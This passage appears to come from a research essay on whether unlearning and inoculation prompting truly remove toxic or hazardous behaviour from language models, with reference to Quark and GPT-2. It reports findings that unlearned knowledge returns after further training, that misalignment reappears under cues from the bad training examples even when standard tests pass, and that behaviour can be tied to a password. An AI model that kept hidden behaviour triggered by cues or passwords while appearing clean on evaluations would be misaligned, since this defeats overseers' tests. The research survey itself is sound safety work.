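Research on machine unlearning offers a relevant test. If a model trained to forget certain answers regains them after further training on text that doesn't contain them, the unlearning probably hid the answers instead of erasing them. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) reviews several such cases and concludes that existing techniques have limited ability to remove hazardous knowledge thoroughly.

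Later results mostly agree that further training can restore unlearned knowledge. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) used WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. After ordinary training on Wikipedia text, models unlearned with earlier methods regained their original biology scores. The paper's own method, K-FADE, held up best against Wikipedia text but not against training on related documents. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods pushed accuracy on the forgotten questions below 0.40 (guessing would give about 0.35). After training on similar but different data, accuracy rose to around 0.50. With the paper's own method, it stayed below 0.40, so recovery may not be inevitable.

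*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) also reports less pessimistic results. After training on Wikipedia text, its unlearned models still scored substantially below the original model on biology and cybersecurity questions. Different unlearning methods or amounts of later training could explain the conflict with the 2026 result.

Researchers also disagree about which kinds of later training risk undoing unlearning. *BLUR* (2025) found that models recovered more of what they had unlearned when the new data overlapped more with the forgotten data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* instead attributes recovery to similar sentence form, even when the new text is about different people or things. Under either explanation, a developer could undo unlearning by accident.

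*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Unlearning may make a model less likely to express some knowledge without changing the distribution of answers that contain it, and later training can then make the model more likely to express it again. The theory covers only knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply directly to GPT-2's toxicity, which comes from pretraining.

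These findings are also hard to apply to Quark because toxicity is a tendency, whereas a forgotten fact has a specific answer that a model is unlikely to guess from unrelated text. A model needs little more than ordinary vocabulary and some knowledge of arguments to write an insult, so even one trained only on polite text might become rude after a little further training. If a Quark model became toxic again, that alone wouldn't prove that it had retained the old behaviour. Testing this would require comparing it with a model that had never been toxic, much like the retrained reference in *When Forgotten Facts Return*.

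### Labelling bad examples on purpose

Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, give a more hopeful view of low tokens. Their method trains a model with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour in the training examples, then omits the instruction at test time. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

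Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training on it changes the model's general behaviour less. Quark's low-reward tokens could work the same way. If the model already gives an insult high probability after r_1, training on one needn't make it ruder after other tokens. This would be another benefit of giving the low bins their own labels.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on toxic text by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 Reddit replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of five instructions that asked for such replies led to less harassment at test time than a safety instruction used only at test time. Irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" worked less well. Instructions that elicited more toxicity before training tended to protect better, with a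 correlation of 0.69. Such instructions can be hard to find, and many of those used in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) failed to elicit the unwanted behaviour.

The need for a meaningful label complicates the comparison with Quark, because a new reward token initially means nothing to the model. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, a meaningless string of characters gave no useful protection. But a label can acquire meaning through training. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob", and that sentence then worked as a label for Spanish. A similar label for capital letters, "You are Alice", worked less well. Quark's tokens also gain meaning during training, so they might begin to protect the model after the first few rounds. Inoculation also differs from Quark in that it limits the spread of a new behaviour, whereas GPT-2 was already toxic before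 Quark's training began.

Inoculation doesn't erase the behaviour either. Tan and colleagues found that other prompts could still bring it out, which is why they distinguish their method from unlearning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after narrow training. Inoculation, mixing in good data and later harmless training often removed the problem on standard tests, but it reappeared when a prompt contained cues from the bad examples, though less often than without these measures. A test that always uses the top token, like Quark's, could miss this kind of behaviour.

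*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tried two ways to control the unwanted behaviour that remains. The first method replaced some of the bad responses under the label with clean ones, which made the behaviour much weaker when the label appeared but still left a substantial amount. Quark's repeated sorting has a similar effect, as better text gradually moves into the low bins. The second method tied the behaviour to a password, so that it was much weaker unless both the password and the original instruction were present. The paper suggests that this could serve as a safeguard in deployment. Deleting Quark's low tokens would be most useful if the behaviour depended on them as strongly as on such a password, but repeated sorting works against that by making the text under those tokens milder.
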